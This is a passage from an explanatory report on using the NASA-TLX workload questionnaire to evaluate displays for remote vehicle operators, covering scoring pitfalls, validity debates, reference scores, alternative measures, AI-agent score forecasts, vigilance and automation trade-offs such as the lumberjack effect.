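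The raw score is a reasonable default for most control rooms. If the same operators do the same job with two displays, a change in the plain average is easy to interpret, and the six separate ratings show which scales contributed to it. Weights are worth collecting when a company wants to know what causes the workload in different jobs, or needs to compare its results with earlier weighted scores. Virtanen and colleagues would limit the raw score to tasks in which the six scales are about equally important. That condition is hard to meet in desk work, where physical demand rarely matters much. But the low physical rating lowers the score for both displays by a similar amount, so it has little effect on a comparison between them.

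A company that collects the weights can calculate both the weighted and the raw score from the same answers. It should choose its main score before seeing the results, because it could otherwise be tempted to report whichever one makes a new display look better.

### Mistakes that change the score

Because the performance scale runs from good to poor, operators can easily mark it in reverse. If the delivery operator had marked 60 instead of 40, the raw score would have risen by about 3 points. If a more confident operator meant 10 but marked 90, the raw score would rise by 13. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo found that performance ratings varied widely and suspected that the reversed scale was one cause. They recommend showing the definitions on screen next to the scales.

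Spoken ratings make this mistake more likely because people tend to associate high numbers with good performance, so Hart and Staveland considered speech the least desirable of the three methods, even though it is the easiest to use. If an operator rates every demand as low but performance as poor, the person running the session can immediately ask whether they meant that. An analyst can also introduce the error later by reversing a scale that already runs in the right direction.

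Researchers often shorten or rewrite the questionnaire. In Hart's survey, 12 articles left out some of the scales and six added new ones. *NASA Task Load Index (NASA TLX)*, a description of the index for air traffic control, lists "emotional stress" in place of frustration, although Hart and Staveland had dropped their stress scale partly because "stress" has so many meanings. Such changes may suit a particular job, but Hart warns that they need testing and that calling every version "NASA-TLX" makes it hard to learn when the original works.

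Leaving out physical demand changes the level of the score, even for desk work. In Mansikka and Virtanen's data, the pilots' six ratings averaged 43, but the same ratings without physical demand would have averaged about 49. Mansikka and Virtanen also suggest a three-scale version with mental demand, temporal demand and frustration. It matched the full scores less closely, with rank correlations of 0.83 for the raw score and 0.76 for the weighted one. Their text and table are inconsistent about whether effort or frustration was rated higher, and anyone copying this version should resolve that first. Studies of remote drivers should keep the physical demand scale in any case.

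Some studies replace the 21 marks with numbers from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7. The lowest answer then has to become 0 and the highest 100. On a scale from 1 to 7, this means subtracting 1, dividing by 6 and multiplying by 100, which turns the middle answer, 4, into 50. Dividing by 7 without first subtracting 1 turns 4 into 57 and the lowest answer into 14. Even with the right conversion, each step is worth about 17 points, which could hide a small difference between two displays.

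Rounding can also shift the results. According to *Design Matters* (2025), neither the scale's appearance nor the way researchers round ratings is standardised, and these inconsistencies may bias results. If operators can mark a paper line anywhere between the printed marks, an analyst who rounds each answer up to the next mark will get scores about 2.5 points higher on average than one who rounds to the nearest mark. This matters little if the same rule applies to everyone, but it could account for part of a small difference between two studies.

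A single rating for a whole shift can also hide short periods of high workload. Suppose an operator's workload is 20 for seven and a half hours and 90 for the half hour in which a storm stops many vehicles at once. The average over time is about 24, but the operator may not report anything close to that. Hart and Staveland point out that people can rate only what they remember, and that each moment's experience is soon replaced by the next. It is better to collect ratings after short blocks of work and after any unusually demanding event, then report the highest ratings as well as the average.

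Ratings also depend on what the operator did just before. An ordinary block of requests may seem easy after a very busy period and hard after an hour with nothing to do. Hart recommends controlling for this and giving people clear examples of low and high workload before they start. In a comparison of an old and a new display, half of the operators should use the new one first.

The last common mistake is failing to record which version operators used. NASA's current page describes the index as a weighted average, but many researchers use the same name for the raw one. If one control room reports 68 and another 53, their operators may have given identical ratings. In Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's study, the group that completed the full version averaged 65.3 with weights and 51.8 without them. A report should therefore include:

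- whether the score is raw or weighted, and how operators chose any weights
- any scales that the researchers removed, added or reworded
- the range of the scales, the rounding rule and whether operators answered on paper, on a computer or aloud
- how much work each rating covered and how soon afterwards operators gave it
- the average of each of the six ratings, so that readers can calculate the raw score themselves

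## What a NASA-TLX score can and cannot show

Suppose the delivery control room tries a new display, and its operators' average NASA-TLX score falls from 55 to 45. Whether the drop shows that the job has become easier, or even that each operator can now handle more vehicles, depends on what the score measures. Researchers still disagree about that nearly 40 years after the index came out.

### Evidence that scores follow the work

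Scores usually rise when researchers make a task harder, which is the main evidence in the index's favour. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reviews experiments with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer program that gives people several cockpit-like jobs at once, such as watching gauges and keeping a marker on a target. Across 19 articles, the mean score was 25.3 for the easy version and 62.8 for the hard one, and the gap was at least 20 points in every article. Smaller increases in difficulty can also raise scores. In *Mental Workload in Neuropsychology*, adults with HIV gave a mean score of 54.3 for a tracking task alone, 60.6 with a second task added and 65.9 with a third.

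Operators also find the index acceptable. *Research on Task Complexity Measurements in Human—Computer Interaction in Nuclear Power Plant* cites an earlier comparison of four rating methods, in which the NASA-TLX and a single overall rating did best on sensitivity and acceptance, and the NASA-TLX was the most acceptable of the four.

The popularity of the NASA-TLX is weaker evidence for it. About 10% of the studies in Hart's survey concerned air traffic control, and 5% remote control, including control of robots and uncrewed vehicles. But according to Babaei and colleagues, the human-factors researcher Joost de Winter has suggested that the index spread partly because NASA published it and later researchers followed earlier ones in using it. The HRI Scale Database, which checks questionnaires against guidelines for developing them, gives the index a score of only 38%. The original research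 did not include a reliability test, for example, or a factor analysis to check whether the six scales measure one thing.

In a larger test of the raw score, *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020) pooled 1,160 questionnaires from four experiments with about 130 hospital doctors and nurses in Switzerland and Germany. The tasks resembled remote assistance, because participants had to work out from a screen what was wrong with a patient they couldn't see. In one experiment, they saw the screen for 3 or 10 seconds. In another, they saw data for six patients at once, two of them critically ill. A third experiment added mental arithmetic as a distraction, and the fourth covered blood-clotting disorders. Participants worked with conventional readings in some trials and with animated pictures in others, where a patient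 with a fever gave off waves of heat.

The researchers predicted how the score should behave if it measured workload, and most of the predictions held. Distraction raised the score. Senior doctors scored 8 points lower than doctors in training, but experienced nurses did not score lower than less experienced ones. Men and women scored about the same. People who answered correctly or felt confident reported less workload. The largest measured difference was between displays, with scores 14 points lower for the animated pictures than for the conventional readings.

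The results from Said and colleagues are good evidence that the raw NASA-TLX score responds to conditions in a diagnostic task, but they are not fully independent. The researchers had invented and patented the animated displays, and they counted the lower scores as a sign of validity because they expected the displays to reduce workload. They did not compare the ratings with heart rate or pupil size. The link between the scores and confidence is partly due to the index itself, which asks people how successful and how insecure they felt. That overlap can't explain the whole link, because ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort followed the same pattern.

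### Workload or perceived difficulty

Some critics argue that people rate how hard a task seemed, not how hard they worked on it. An operator who gives up on a confusing scene after five seconds and one who studies it for a minute may both call it very demanding, although only the second worked hard.

McKendrick and Cherry tested this argument in 2018 with a simple spatial memory task and concluded that the NASA-TLX failed as a measure of the workload people experience. Babaei and colleagues cite their study among the evidence of weaknesses in the index. Participants in the study also seemed to interpret the separate ratings differently, with no consistent pattern. If the same is true in a control room, a designer who responds to high frustration ratings could be fixing a problem that has little to do with workload.

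One reply is that the index includes difficulty on purpose, through its three demand scales, and that the effort scale should separate the operator who gave up from the one who kept looking. Perceived difficulty may also be what a company wants to know when it chooses between displays. The distinction between difficulty and effort matters more for staffing, where the company needs to know how much the work demands of the operator. A single experiment with a simple memory task doesn't settle how the scales behave in remote operation, but a company could run its own check. It could give operators the same requests twice, once with an instruction to inspect every camera before answering. The instruction should add effort without making the scenes harder, so if the effort ratings stayed the same, the company would have reason to doubt them.

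### Whether the six ratings can be averaged

Another objection concerns averaging the ratings. Numbers on an ordinal scale show only order. Places in a race are ordinal, because the winner may have finished one second or ten minutes ahead of the runner-up. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same change as a rise from 20 to 30. An average makes sense for temperatures but can mislead with ranks.

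Suppose one operator rates two displays on two of the scales:

| | Mental demand | Temporal demand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Display B | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Display B appears to cause more workload. But if the ratings are only ordinal, the size of the step from 55 to 70 is unknown. It might be large enough that the 70 should be a 90. Display A would then average 60 and appear to cause more workload than Display B, even though the operator ranked all four experiences in the same order. Measurement theorists call a conclusion meaningless when it depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers like this.

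In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) tested what kind of scale the six ratings form. They found that each rating could usually be treated as an interval scale for a group of people, but only as an ordinal scale for an individual. Their results also suggested that both the weighted and raw combined scores are meaningless. They recommend analysing the six ratings separately.

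The subscales can be sound even when the overall score is not. If every 10-point step in frustration is the same size, and so is every 10-point step in mental demand, 10 points of frustration still need not equal 10 points of mental demand. Averaging the scores treats these points as equal, and weighting the subscales replaces that assumption with another.

One argument for using the total score is that it responds to changes in the task. Hart also argues that the six ratings tend to move together because they all measure aspects of the same thing. Hertzum (2022), in *Associations among workload dimensions, performance, and situational characteristics*, reviewed 384 papers and likewise found that the scales measure related things.

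The objection is strongest when the ratings move in different directions, as in the example. If mental demand falls while frustration rises, whether the total rises or falls depends on how the analyst scales and weights the two, so the separate ratings are more informative. If a new display lowers all six group averages, the total falls under any scaling or weighting, and only the size of the fall is in doubt. The same applies to the hospital result, where all five of the ratings that Said and colleagues used were lower with the animated displays.

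Percentage comparisons need even more caution. Research that Babaei and colleagues cite suggests an S-shaped relationship between workload and people's ratings of it, so equal steps on the scale do not represent equal changes in workload, and a score of 80 doesn't mean a third more workload than a score of 60. For statistical tests, they recommend methods that use only the order of the ratings, or models designed for ordered answers. Bolton and colleagues' finding about groups would not require such strict methods. A cautious analyst can run both the stricter and the less strict tests to see whether the conclusion changes.

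### Disagreement with other measures

*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) shows that workload ratings, physiological measures and spare attention often don't rise and fall together, though they should if workload is a single state of the operator. In one earlier experiment, workload ratings and the readings from five kinds of physiological sensor were largely independent of one another.

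Four simulation studies of work such as running a nuclear plant and operating uncrewed ground and air vehicles gave a more mixed result. Whenever the researchers made the work harder, the ratings rose and at least one bodily measure changed, but which one depended on the task. Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, is supposed to fall as workload rises, but in some of the studies it rose. The ratings also didn't reliably indicate how well people performed.

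Poor measurement probably explains part of the disagreement, since errors in either measure weaken the link between them. Matthews and colleagues doubt that it explains everything, and they suggest two ways forward. The practical one is to judge the score by whether it predicts something important, such as errors or the ability to take on another task, rather than by whether it captures some inner quantity. A control room that took this approach would keep the index only if it helped to predict these outcomes. The other is to treat ratings as a measure of how people perceive their own state, which may be only loosely connected to what their brains and bodies are doing.

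Some studies find that workload ratings, physiological signs and secondary-task results agree, and agreement may be better when researchers track changes within one person than when they compare people. Said and colleagues also cite studies in which NASA-TLX scores matched other workload questionnaires and physiological signs of stress. But the measures disagree often enough that a company shouldn't swap one for another partway through a trial and treat the results as continuous.

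### A review and a failed test

Babaei and colleagues examined both how researchers use the NASA-TLX and whether it works on an ordinary computer task. For the review, they randomly sampled 75 of the 270 papers that measured mental workload and were published between 2011 and 2020 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. All but two of the 270 used the index.

The sampled papers used 22 different terms for what the index measured, including "cognitive load" and "task difficulty". Only 14 reported using the raw score and two the weighted score, and most of the rest left it unclear. Fourteen described altered scales. Twenty compared the separate ratings without calculating a total, which Babaei and colleagues regard as a mistake if the aim is to measure workload. But Bolton and colleagues recommend this practice, and Hart considers the separate ratings one of the strengths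 of the index. A control room can accommodate both views by publishing the six average ratings alongside the total.

In the experiment, 98 people typed with a single key. Groups of letters lit up in turn on the screen, and participants pressed the space bar when the group they wanted was lit. Each group stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard version. Participants in the hard version needed about twice as many steps per letter, 11.8 compared with 5.6. Yet their average workload score was 48, compared with 52 in the easy version, and the difference was not statistically significant.

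The participants also completed the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, which has 17 questions about specific demands such as short-term memory or recognising words. It did not distinguish the two versions either, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with the NASA-TLX scores. However, the six NASA-TLX ratings were reasonably consistent with one another.

This result counts against the index, since 98 people is a large sample by the standards of the field. But the experiment may have been a weak test. Each step in the hard version took half as long, so 11.8 steps per letter took about 5.9 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds per letter in the easy version. Participants in both groups therefore typed at about the same speed, and those in the hard version may not have felt much worse off. Each person also tried only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. Babaei and colleagues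 accept that one online experiment can't invalidate the index. But the experiment shows why a control room comparing two displays should have the same operators try both, and why similar scores don't prove that workload was the same.

### What ratings miss on a shift

People rate workload relative to the range of work they have experienced. An operator who has only known quiet shifts might give a moderately busy hour a 70, while one who has worked through several storms might give it a 40. Hart recognises this as a general weakness of ratings. Scores from two control rooms are therefore hard to compare, even if both use the questionnaire in the same way.

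Carry-over from one task to the next may be a smaller problem when the instructions are clear. Before each round of typing, Babaei and colleagues gave participants an easy or a hard memory test, then told them to rate only the typing. The scores averaged 49.9 after the easy test and 50.6 after the hard one. This is limited evidence, because the same ratings also did not reflect a change in the typing itself. An operator who has just handled a series of difficult requests also lacks such a clear separation between tasks.

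Operators give their ratings after the task, when they may already know how it turned out. Babaei and colleagues note that high workload can lead to failure, but failure can also raise perceived workload. An operator who learns that a vehicle clipped a lorry may remember the request as more demanding than it felt at the time. In a simulator trial, it is safer to collect ratings before telling operators their results.

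A single rating can hide both a brief spike in workload during a quiet shift and how long the work lasted. An operator who works at a steady 40 for two hours has the same average and peak workload as one who does so for an hour, but twice the total. A framework by Xie and Salvendy, which Babaei and colleagues describe, separates peak, average and total workload and suggests that all three influence a rating. Nobody knows how much each one contributes, so the score alone can't show whether to spread out the peaks or shorten the shift.

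*NASA Task Load Index (NASA TLX)*, a description of the index for air traffic control, notes that controllers are generally reluctant to admit to emotional stress. Remote operators may be just as reluctant if their supervisor reads the answers, or may exaggerate if they think a high score will bring more staff. The description advises promising controllers that nobody will disclose individual results that could identify them.

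Finally, the total mixes the demands of the work with the operator's reaction to them. Suppose the new delivery display shows a green tick after every answer, correct or not. Operators feel more successful, so their performance rating improves from 60 to 20 and their frustration rating falls from 50 to 30. The other four ratings stay the same. The raw score drops by 10 points, as in the example at the start of this section, although the requests are just as demanding and the operators are working just as hard.

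In *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)* (2022), Helton, Jackson and colleagues tried to reduce this mixing of work and feelings by replacing the frustration scale with one for emotional demand and the performance scale with one for the demand of monitoring one's own performance. But it may never be possible to separate the two entirely. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) pooled 170 studies and linked greater mental effort with more negative feelings, so some frustration may come with any hard thinking, no matter how good the display is.

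### Reference values and the missing limit

A manager who sees a score of 55 will want to know whether that is high. Two researchers have collected published scores to help answer this. Rebecca Grier's 2015 analysis covered 1,173 scores from 237 papers, which ranged from about 6 to 88.5. Morten Hertzum's 2021 review covered 556 papers, whose scores spread evenly around an average of 42. Hertzum also reviewed 87 studies of healthcare work. These are some of the values that Babaei and colleagues, Said and colleagues and other papers quote from the three reviews:

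| Work | Typical score | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting with nothing to do (two samples) | 12 and 15 | – |
| Driving a car | 42 | 28 to 52 |
| Tracking tasks | 51 | – |
| Monitoring tasks | 52 | 40 to 63 |
| Healthcare in real settings | 49 | – |
| Nurses in real settings | 63 | – |
| Physicians in real settings | 40 | – |

By these figures, 55 is an ordinary score for monitoring. The comparison is rough, because the published scores come from different versions of the index and the monitoring tasks included laboratory tests such as detecting speech. Scores can also depend on the setting. Healthcare studies averaged 42 without real patients and 49 in real settings, though the tasks may also have differed. A control room that tests operators only in a simulator shouldn't assume that live work will get the same score.

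A typical score also doesn't show that a workload is safe, because the table covers only what people reported, not how many of them were making mistakes. Some publications nevertheless attach labels to scores. *User Experience Evaluation of a Spinal Surgery Robot* repeats a scheme in which 0 to 9 is low, 10 to 29 medium, 30 to 49 rather high, 50 to 79 high and 80 to 100 very high. Under this scheme, people who only waited had a medium workload, and the typical monitoring task has a high one. Labels like these are a poor basis for deciding when an operator has too much to do.

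Hart calls the point at which workload becomes too high a "redline" and wrote in 2006 that researchers were a long way from finding one that would hold across tasks. Few studies had proposed one. In the experiments with cockpit-like tasks, average scores for the easy version went as high as 56 and those for the hard version as low as 45, so a score of 50 could have come from either. A universal limit would also have to apply to people who use the scale differently and to jobs in which mistakes have very different consequences. It would miss operators who report little workload because they haven't noticed a hazard.

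A control room can still compare its operators' scores with their earlier ones. If the same operators usually score about 40 after a simulated hour and one week they score 60, something has probably changed, and the subscale ratings may indicate where to look. The control room can investigate the rise without first deciding that 60 is dangerous.

### Other ways to measure workload

The main alternatives each solve one of the problems with the NASA-TLX and introduce another:

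| Measure | How it works | What it adds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating during the task | The operator gives one number every few minutes | Shows peaks as they happen | Interrupts the work and doesn't identify the source |
| Secondary task | The operator also responds to a light or tone | Measures spare attention in seconds | Adds to the workload |
| Heart measures | A sensor records heart rate and its variability | Needs no answers from the operator | Can change in opposite directions in different tasks |
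| Eye measures | A camera tracks gaze and pupil size | Records continuously, and gaze shows what the operator looked at | Needs special equipment, and light also changes the pupil |

The Instantaneous Self-Assessment is one such single rating. Researchers designed it for repeated use during a task, to track workload over time. It suits remote operation because it would show a short peak in workload that one rating at the end of a shift would hide. Operators could answer between requests, but the busiest periods would then have the fewest ratings, so the record should show when an operator was too busy to answer.

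A secondary task measures workload through response time, on the assumption that people respond more slowly when they have less attention to spare. Matthews and colleagues explain that this can reveal strain even while performance on the main task stays steady. Response times also have a true zero and equal units, which avoids the measurement problem with ratings. The extra task belongs in a simulator, because an operator deciding whether a real street is clear shouldn't also have to watch for a test light.

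Sensors can record physiological signals without interrupting the operator, but researchers have not agreed on which signals are the most reliable. These signals can also change for reasons other than workload. Heart rate rises when an operator stands up, and pupils shrink when the screen brightens because a vehicle's camera has turned towards the sun. Continuous recording also raises privacy concerns, and an operator may object more to wearing a heart monitor than to answering the six NASA-TLX questions.

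For most control rooms, the sensible combination is the NASA-TLX after each simulated block and a single rating every few minutes during it. A secondary task is worth adding if the company needs to know how much attention operators have left. If the measures disagree, the recordings may explain why, but averaging the measures would hide the disagreement. For example, an operator who responds slowly to the light but reports low workload may be absorbed in one camera feed.

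### Predicting scores with AI agents

*Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to obtain NASA-TLX scores from AI agents instead of from people who had done the work. The researchers recruited 162 people to write emails, shop on a website or solve a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Each person did a basic version of one task and two harder versions, one in which the task itself was more complex and one in which poor presentation made it more laborious. The agents, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then forecast the scores for the same tasks.

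The researchers gave the agents four kinds of instructions. The forecasts were closest to people's ratings when an agent had to imagine itself as a human and carry out the task before rating it. Agents that only read the task materials tended to change their ratings too much in response to the added difficulty. With the best instructions, the correlation between the agents' average ratings and people's reached 0.83 for the chatbot task.

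That figure may overstate how useful the forecasts are for design. Kuo and colleagues calculated it across all six scales, so part of the agreement could come simply from agents rating desk work as more mentally than physically demanding. Comparing versions of a task was a more difficult test. Agents and people both rated the two harder versions above the basic one, but on the email and website tasks they disagreed about which of the two was worse. On the website, people reported more workload when the layout was poor, while the agents forecast more when the purchase was complicated.

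A designer who relied on the agents to choose between a complicated display and a badly arranged one could therefore choose wrongly. None of the tasks involved supervising a machine, time pressure from a queue or hours with little to do. Kuo and colleagues suggest using forecasts to improve a design before studying it with people, not to replace those studies. That would also be reasonable in remote operation. A control room might run agents through ten draft displays to find the obviously clumsy ones, then test the best two with its operators.

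### What a difference in scores can support

The fall from 55 to 45 in the delivery control room could support the narrow but useful claim that the company's operators found this work less demanding with the new display. Suppose 20 operators used both displays on similar requests, half of them starting with the new one, and completed the same version of the questionnaire each time. If the change in score varied between operators with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average fall would run from about 3 to 17 points.

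A trial of a new display could not use NASA-TLX scores to show that workload fell by 18%, because the scale doesn't support percentages. It also could not show that the display removed the worst moments of a shift unless operators rated their workload during those moments. The results would apply only to the kinds of requests in the trial, so if those were all blocked lanes in daylight, they would provide little evidence about police cordons at night.

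The separate ratings can make the claim more specific. If mental demand, temporal demand and effort all fell, the display probably made the requests easier to handle. If only performance and frustration improved, operators may have just felt better about the same work. That could still be worthwhile, since people have to do this job for years, but it is a different benefit from easier work, which a designer might want to advertise.

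If the average had fallen by only 3 points, with the same spread, the interval would have run from a rise of about 4 points to a fall of 10. The company couldn't then have concluded that the displays were equally demanding, because the result would be compatible with both no effect and a worthwhile one. Hart points out that when scores don't change, it is almost impossible to tell whether the index missed a real difference or there was none.

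Even a clear 10-point drop in the NASA-TLX score would not show that operators had become better at spotting unsafe plans, or that they could handle more vehicles. To find that out, the company would have to give them more vehicles in the simulator and count the hazards they miss.

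## Weighing workload, speed and accuracy together

A company can test whether a display that lowers workload also improves oversight by measuring workload, time and accuracy on the same requests and considering the three results together.

### Four patterns in a test

Suppose the delivery control room tests a change to its displays, its software or its rules. Workload can rise or fall, and oversight can get better or worse:

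| | Oversight gets better | Oversight gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Workload falls** | The change removed work that operators did slowly or badly | Operators check less, or leave the checking to the software |
| **Workload rises** | Operators look harder, or have more useful information to take in | The work exceeds what operators can handle |

In *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared full remote control with shared control when ten novices used a construction robot to drill into a wall. Under shared control, the novice chose the spot and brought the drill close to it, and the robot lined it up and drilled. Shared control raised the success rate from 53% to 82% and cut the average time for successful attempts from 92.5 seconds to 38.7. The novices also rated their workload much lower. The robot had taken over the alignment,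 which they did badly. Their successful holes were 15 degrees off the perpendicular on average under full remote control, compared with about 2 degrees under shared control.

Worse oversight is harder to spot when workload also falls, as with the delivery operator who approves every plan without looking. A company that tests a new display without deliberately including unsafe plans could mistake the lower workload for a success.

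Higher workload can accompany better oversight. If a new rule makes operators check every camera before approving a plan, their effort ratings should rise, and they may catch more police cordons. The company then needs a longer test to see whether they can keep this up for a whole shift. When workload rises and oversight gets worse, as happened with the aviation students who worked under tight deadlines, operators probably need more time or fewer tasks.

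Sometimes only one of the measures changes, which the psychologists Peter Hancock and Gerald Matthews call an insensitivity. They use "association" when workload and performance agree and "dissociation" when they conflict. If operators' accuracy stays at 92% while their workload score climbs from 40 to 60, they may be keeping up by trying harder, which would leave them little in reserve for a storm. If accuracy falls and the workload score stays the same, operators may not have noticed that they are doing worse, so the company can't count on them to report the problem.

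### Why ratings and performance part ways

In a report for NASA, *The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance*, Yeh and Wickens (1984) tested an explanation for this dissociation that starts from the idea that people have several partly separate mental resources. Seeing and hearing draw on different resources, as do speaking and moving the hands, and thinking and responding. Two tasks interfere most when they need the same resources, which is why most people can follow a map while listening to the radio but not while reading a message.

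Performance depends on all of these resources. A workload rating depends on what people can observe about their own thinking, which is mainly how much effort they are making in total and how much they have to keep in mind. The theory therefore predicts particular mismatches:

| Change | Effect on performance | Effect on rated workload |
|---|---|---|
| Two easy tasks replace one hard task | Better | Higher |
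| Two tasks compete for the same resources instead of using different ones | Much worse | Little or no change |
| The person tries harder | Better | Higher |

In earlier experiments, people had to keep a cursor on a moving target. They performed better on two easy tasks at once than on one hard task, but rated the easy pair as more work. A display that predicted the cursor's path also improved their control, but they had to watch both the cursor and the prediction, and they rated the workload higher than would be expected from their performance.

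Yeh and Wickens had built the theory partly to fit those results, so their three new experiments, which combined target tracking with a memory task in various ways, are a better test of it. As predicted, performance improved and rated workload rose when people invested more effort, and the ratings were less sensitive than performance to competition between tasks. Yeh and Wickens had also predicted that the demands of responding would affect the ratings less than the demands of perceiving and thinking, but they affected the ratings just as much. Wickens and Yeh (1988) later added, in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload*, that performance also depends on how efficiently people use the effort they invest.

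These laboratory tasks were far simpler than diagnosing a blocked street, but they suggest two mistakes a control room could make. Suppose it can warn operators about approaching storms with either a weather map on the screen or spoken announcements. Operators might rate the two about equally demanding but miss more cyclists with the map, because it competes with the camera feeds for their visual attention. The control room would not discover this from the ratings alone. It might also reject a display that shows where each vehicle is about to go because operators rate it as more work, even though it helps them stop bad plans.

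### Long quiet shifts

Operators who have little to do can also find the work demanding. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published research on why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer for two hours as it moved round a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second, and slightly more after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

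Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in a 2008 review that performance declines because sustained watching uses up a limited capacity for attention, not because the work is too easy and people get bored. People who watch for rare signals rate their workload as high, and the ratings rise when the signals become harder to distinguish. They also become more distressed and less engaged during the task. Blood flow in the brain changes as performance declines, which the reviewers took as independent evidence for their explanation. Published NASA-TLX scores also fit this explanation, since monitoring tasks typically score far higher than waiting with nothing to do.

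The remedy depends on why operators miss hazards. If they are bored, a second task between alerts might keep them attentive. If they have run short of attention, a second task could make things worse, and they would do better with a break or a shorter turn at the screens. Both causes may contribute, and either could explain the misses that researchers attribute to wandering minds.

Evidence from vehicles is less consistent than evidence from the laboratory. In the Norwegian ferry simulator, longer monitoring bored people but had little effect on how well they intervened. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes similarly mixed findings on people who supervise partially automated cars. Some studies found that supervision left drivers with an unsuitable workload, while others found about the same workload as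 in ordinary driving.

Drivers' own opinions may not be enough to establish whether they are ready to respond. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports on an experiment at Macquarie University in Australia in which people using automated driving systems recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving. Those using automation also overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond.

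A high workload score after an uneventful shift may accurately reflect hard work. A low score is more ambiguous, because the operator may have had reliable alerts or may have stopped looking. To tell these apart, a control room can plant hazards evenly through a shift and compare the share that operators catch in the first half-hour with the share they catch later. This check matters most in jobs without alerts, such as watching camera feeds.

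### When the automation fails

Researchers have long argued about automation that lowers workload but worsens oversight. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided a task into four stages: collecting information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more of the work within a stage or took over a later one. In the delivery control room, software that only outlines a lorry on the screen would have a low degree of automation. It would have a higher degree if it also proposed a way round the lorry, and a higher one still if it set off unless the operator objected.

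The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A positive figure means that the outcome tended to rise with the degree of automation:

| Outcome | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 |
| Rated workload | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

More automation helped with routine work, but left people less able to take over when it failed. Its effect on workload was weak. Of the 12 experiments that measured workload, six found it was lower with more automation, two found it was higher and four found no relationship. The trade-off between routine work and failures was much stronger in experiments where the automation moved from interpreting information to choosing actions, although few of these tested what happened after a failure.

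Wickens (2021) calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying in its title, *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*. The proposed cause is that people who no longer choose or carry out the actions pay less attention to the state of the system. In one of the 18 experiments, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people performed best while a computer carried out the actions, but when it failed, they recovered less well than people who had been carrying out the actions themselves. A smaller reduction in automation may also help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets for pilots. Pilots who still made the final decision to fire responded faster on a separate monitoring task than those with full automation.

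Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in nuclear control rooms, doubt that the effect applies to skilled people doing complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and none of those four showed the full trade-off. In one, airline pilots did better with more automation during routine flight. In another, military personnel routing drones did worse with it. The other two, one of them with air traffic controllers, showed no effect on any measure.

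Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then analysed an experiment of their own. Licensed crews worked through realistic computerised procedures, automated to different degrees, in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts a fall. They found no effect of the degree of automation on workload or on how well crews handled failures.

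In the same issue of the journal, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had tested something other than the lumberjack effect ("DOA" is the degree of automation). In the simulator, a valve failed to close but the computerised procedures kept working, so there was little reason to expect more help with procedures to make the crews worse at dealing with the failure. The measure of situation awareness also relied on asking operators which readings were important. An experienced operator could answer from general knowledge without knowing whether a particular valve was open.

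They had three further objections. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and failures. With eight crews in each condition, it might have missed a real effect. Operators' answers about whether the automation had left them out of the loop did follow the lumberjack pattern, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given those answers little weight because performance did not change.

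The objection about the valve seems the most important for remote operation, because remote operators face both kinds of failure. A lorry that blocks the street is like the stuck valve. The software may detect it correctly and help the operator deal with it, and the nuclear experiment gives some reason to expect that more such help does no harm. A proposed route through a police cordon is a failure of the software itself, which is closer to what the 2014 meta-analysis covered. But the meta-analysis relied mostly on students with a few hours' practice, and it counted only whether each effect was statistically significant, not how large it was. It is good reason to test for the lumberjack effect in a control room, but it can't be used to predict the effect's size.

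Experiments that compare students directly with professionals would help settle the matter. The NRC has done this for other questions about nuclear control rooms. It ran three large experiments with novices, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator.

In a simulated air traffic control study published in 2025, 192 people had software that highlighted aircraft on a collision course, software that resolved the conflict by itself, or both. The software failed once. When the resolving software failed but the highlighting still worked, people noticed about 24 seconds sooner than those who had only the resolving software. But people who had only the highlighting were more likely to miss a failure than people who had only the resolving software, by 42 percentage points. This is the opposite of what the simple version of the lumberjack effect predicts. People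 seem to have relied on the highlights to decide where to look, so they missed an aircraft that wasn't highlighted.

Researchers were still arguing in 2024 about what should count as a failure of automation, but a control room can run its own test before they agree. For each degree of automation it is considering, it can give operators a long run of correct proposals followed by a wrong one, then compare how many operators catch the error. The test should also include a hazard that the software fails to flag, because operators may handle a bad proposal well and still miss a hazard when no alert appears.

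### A robotic arm on a simulated moon

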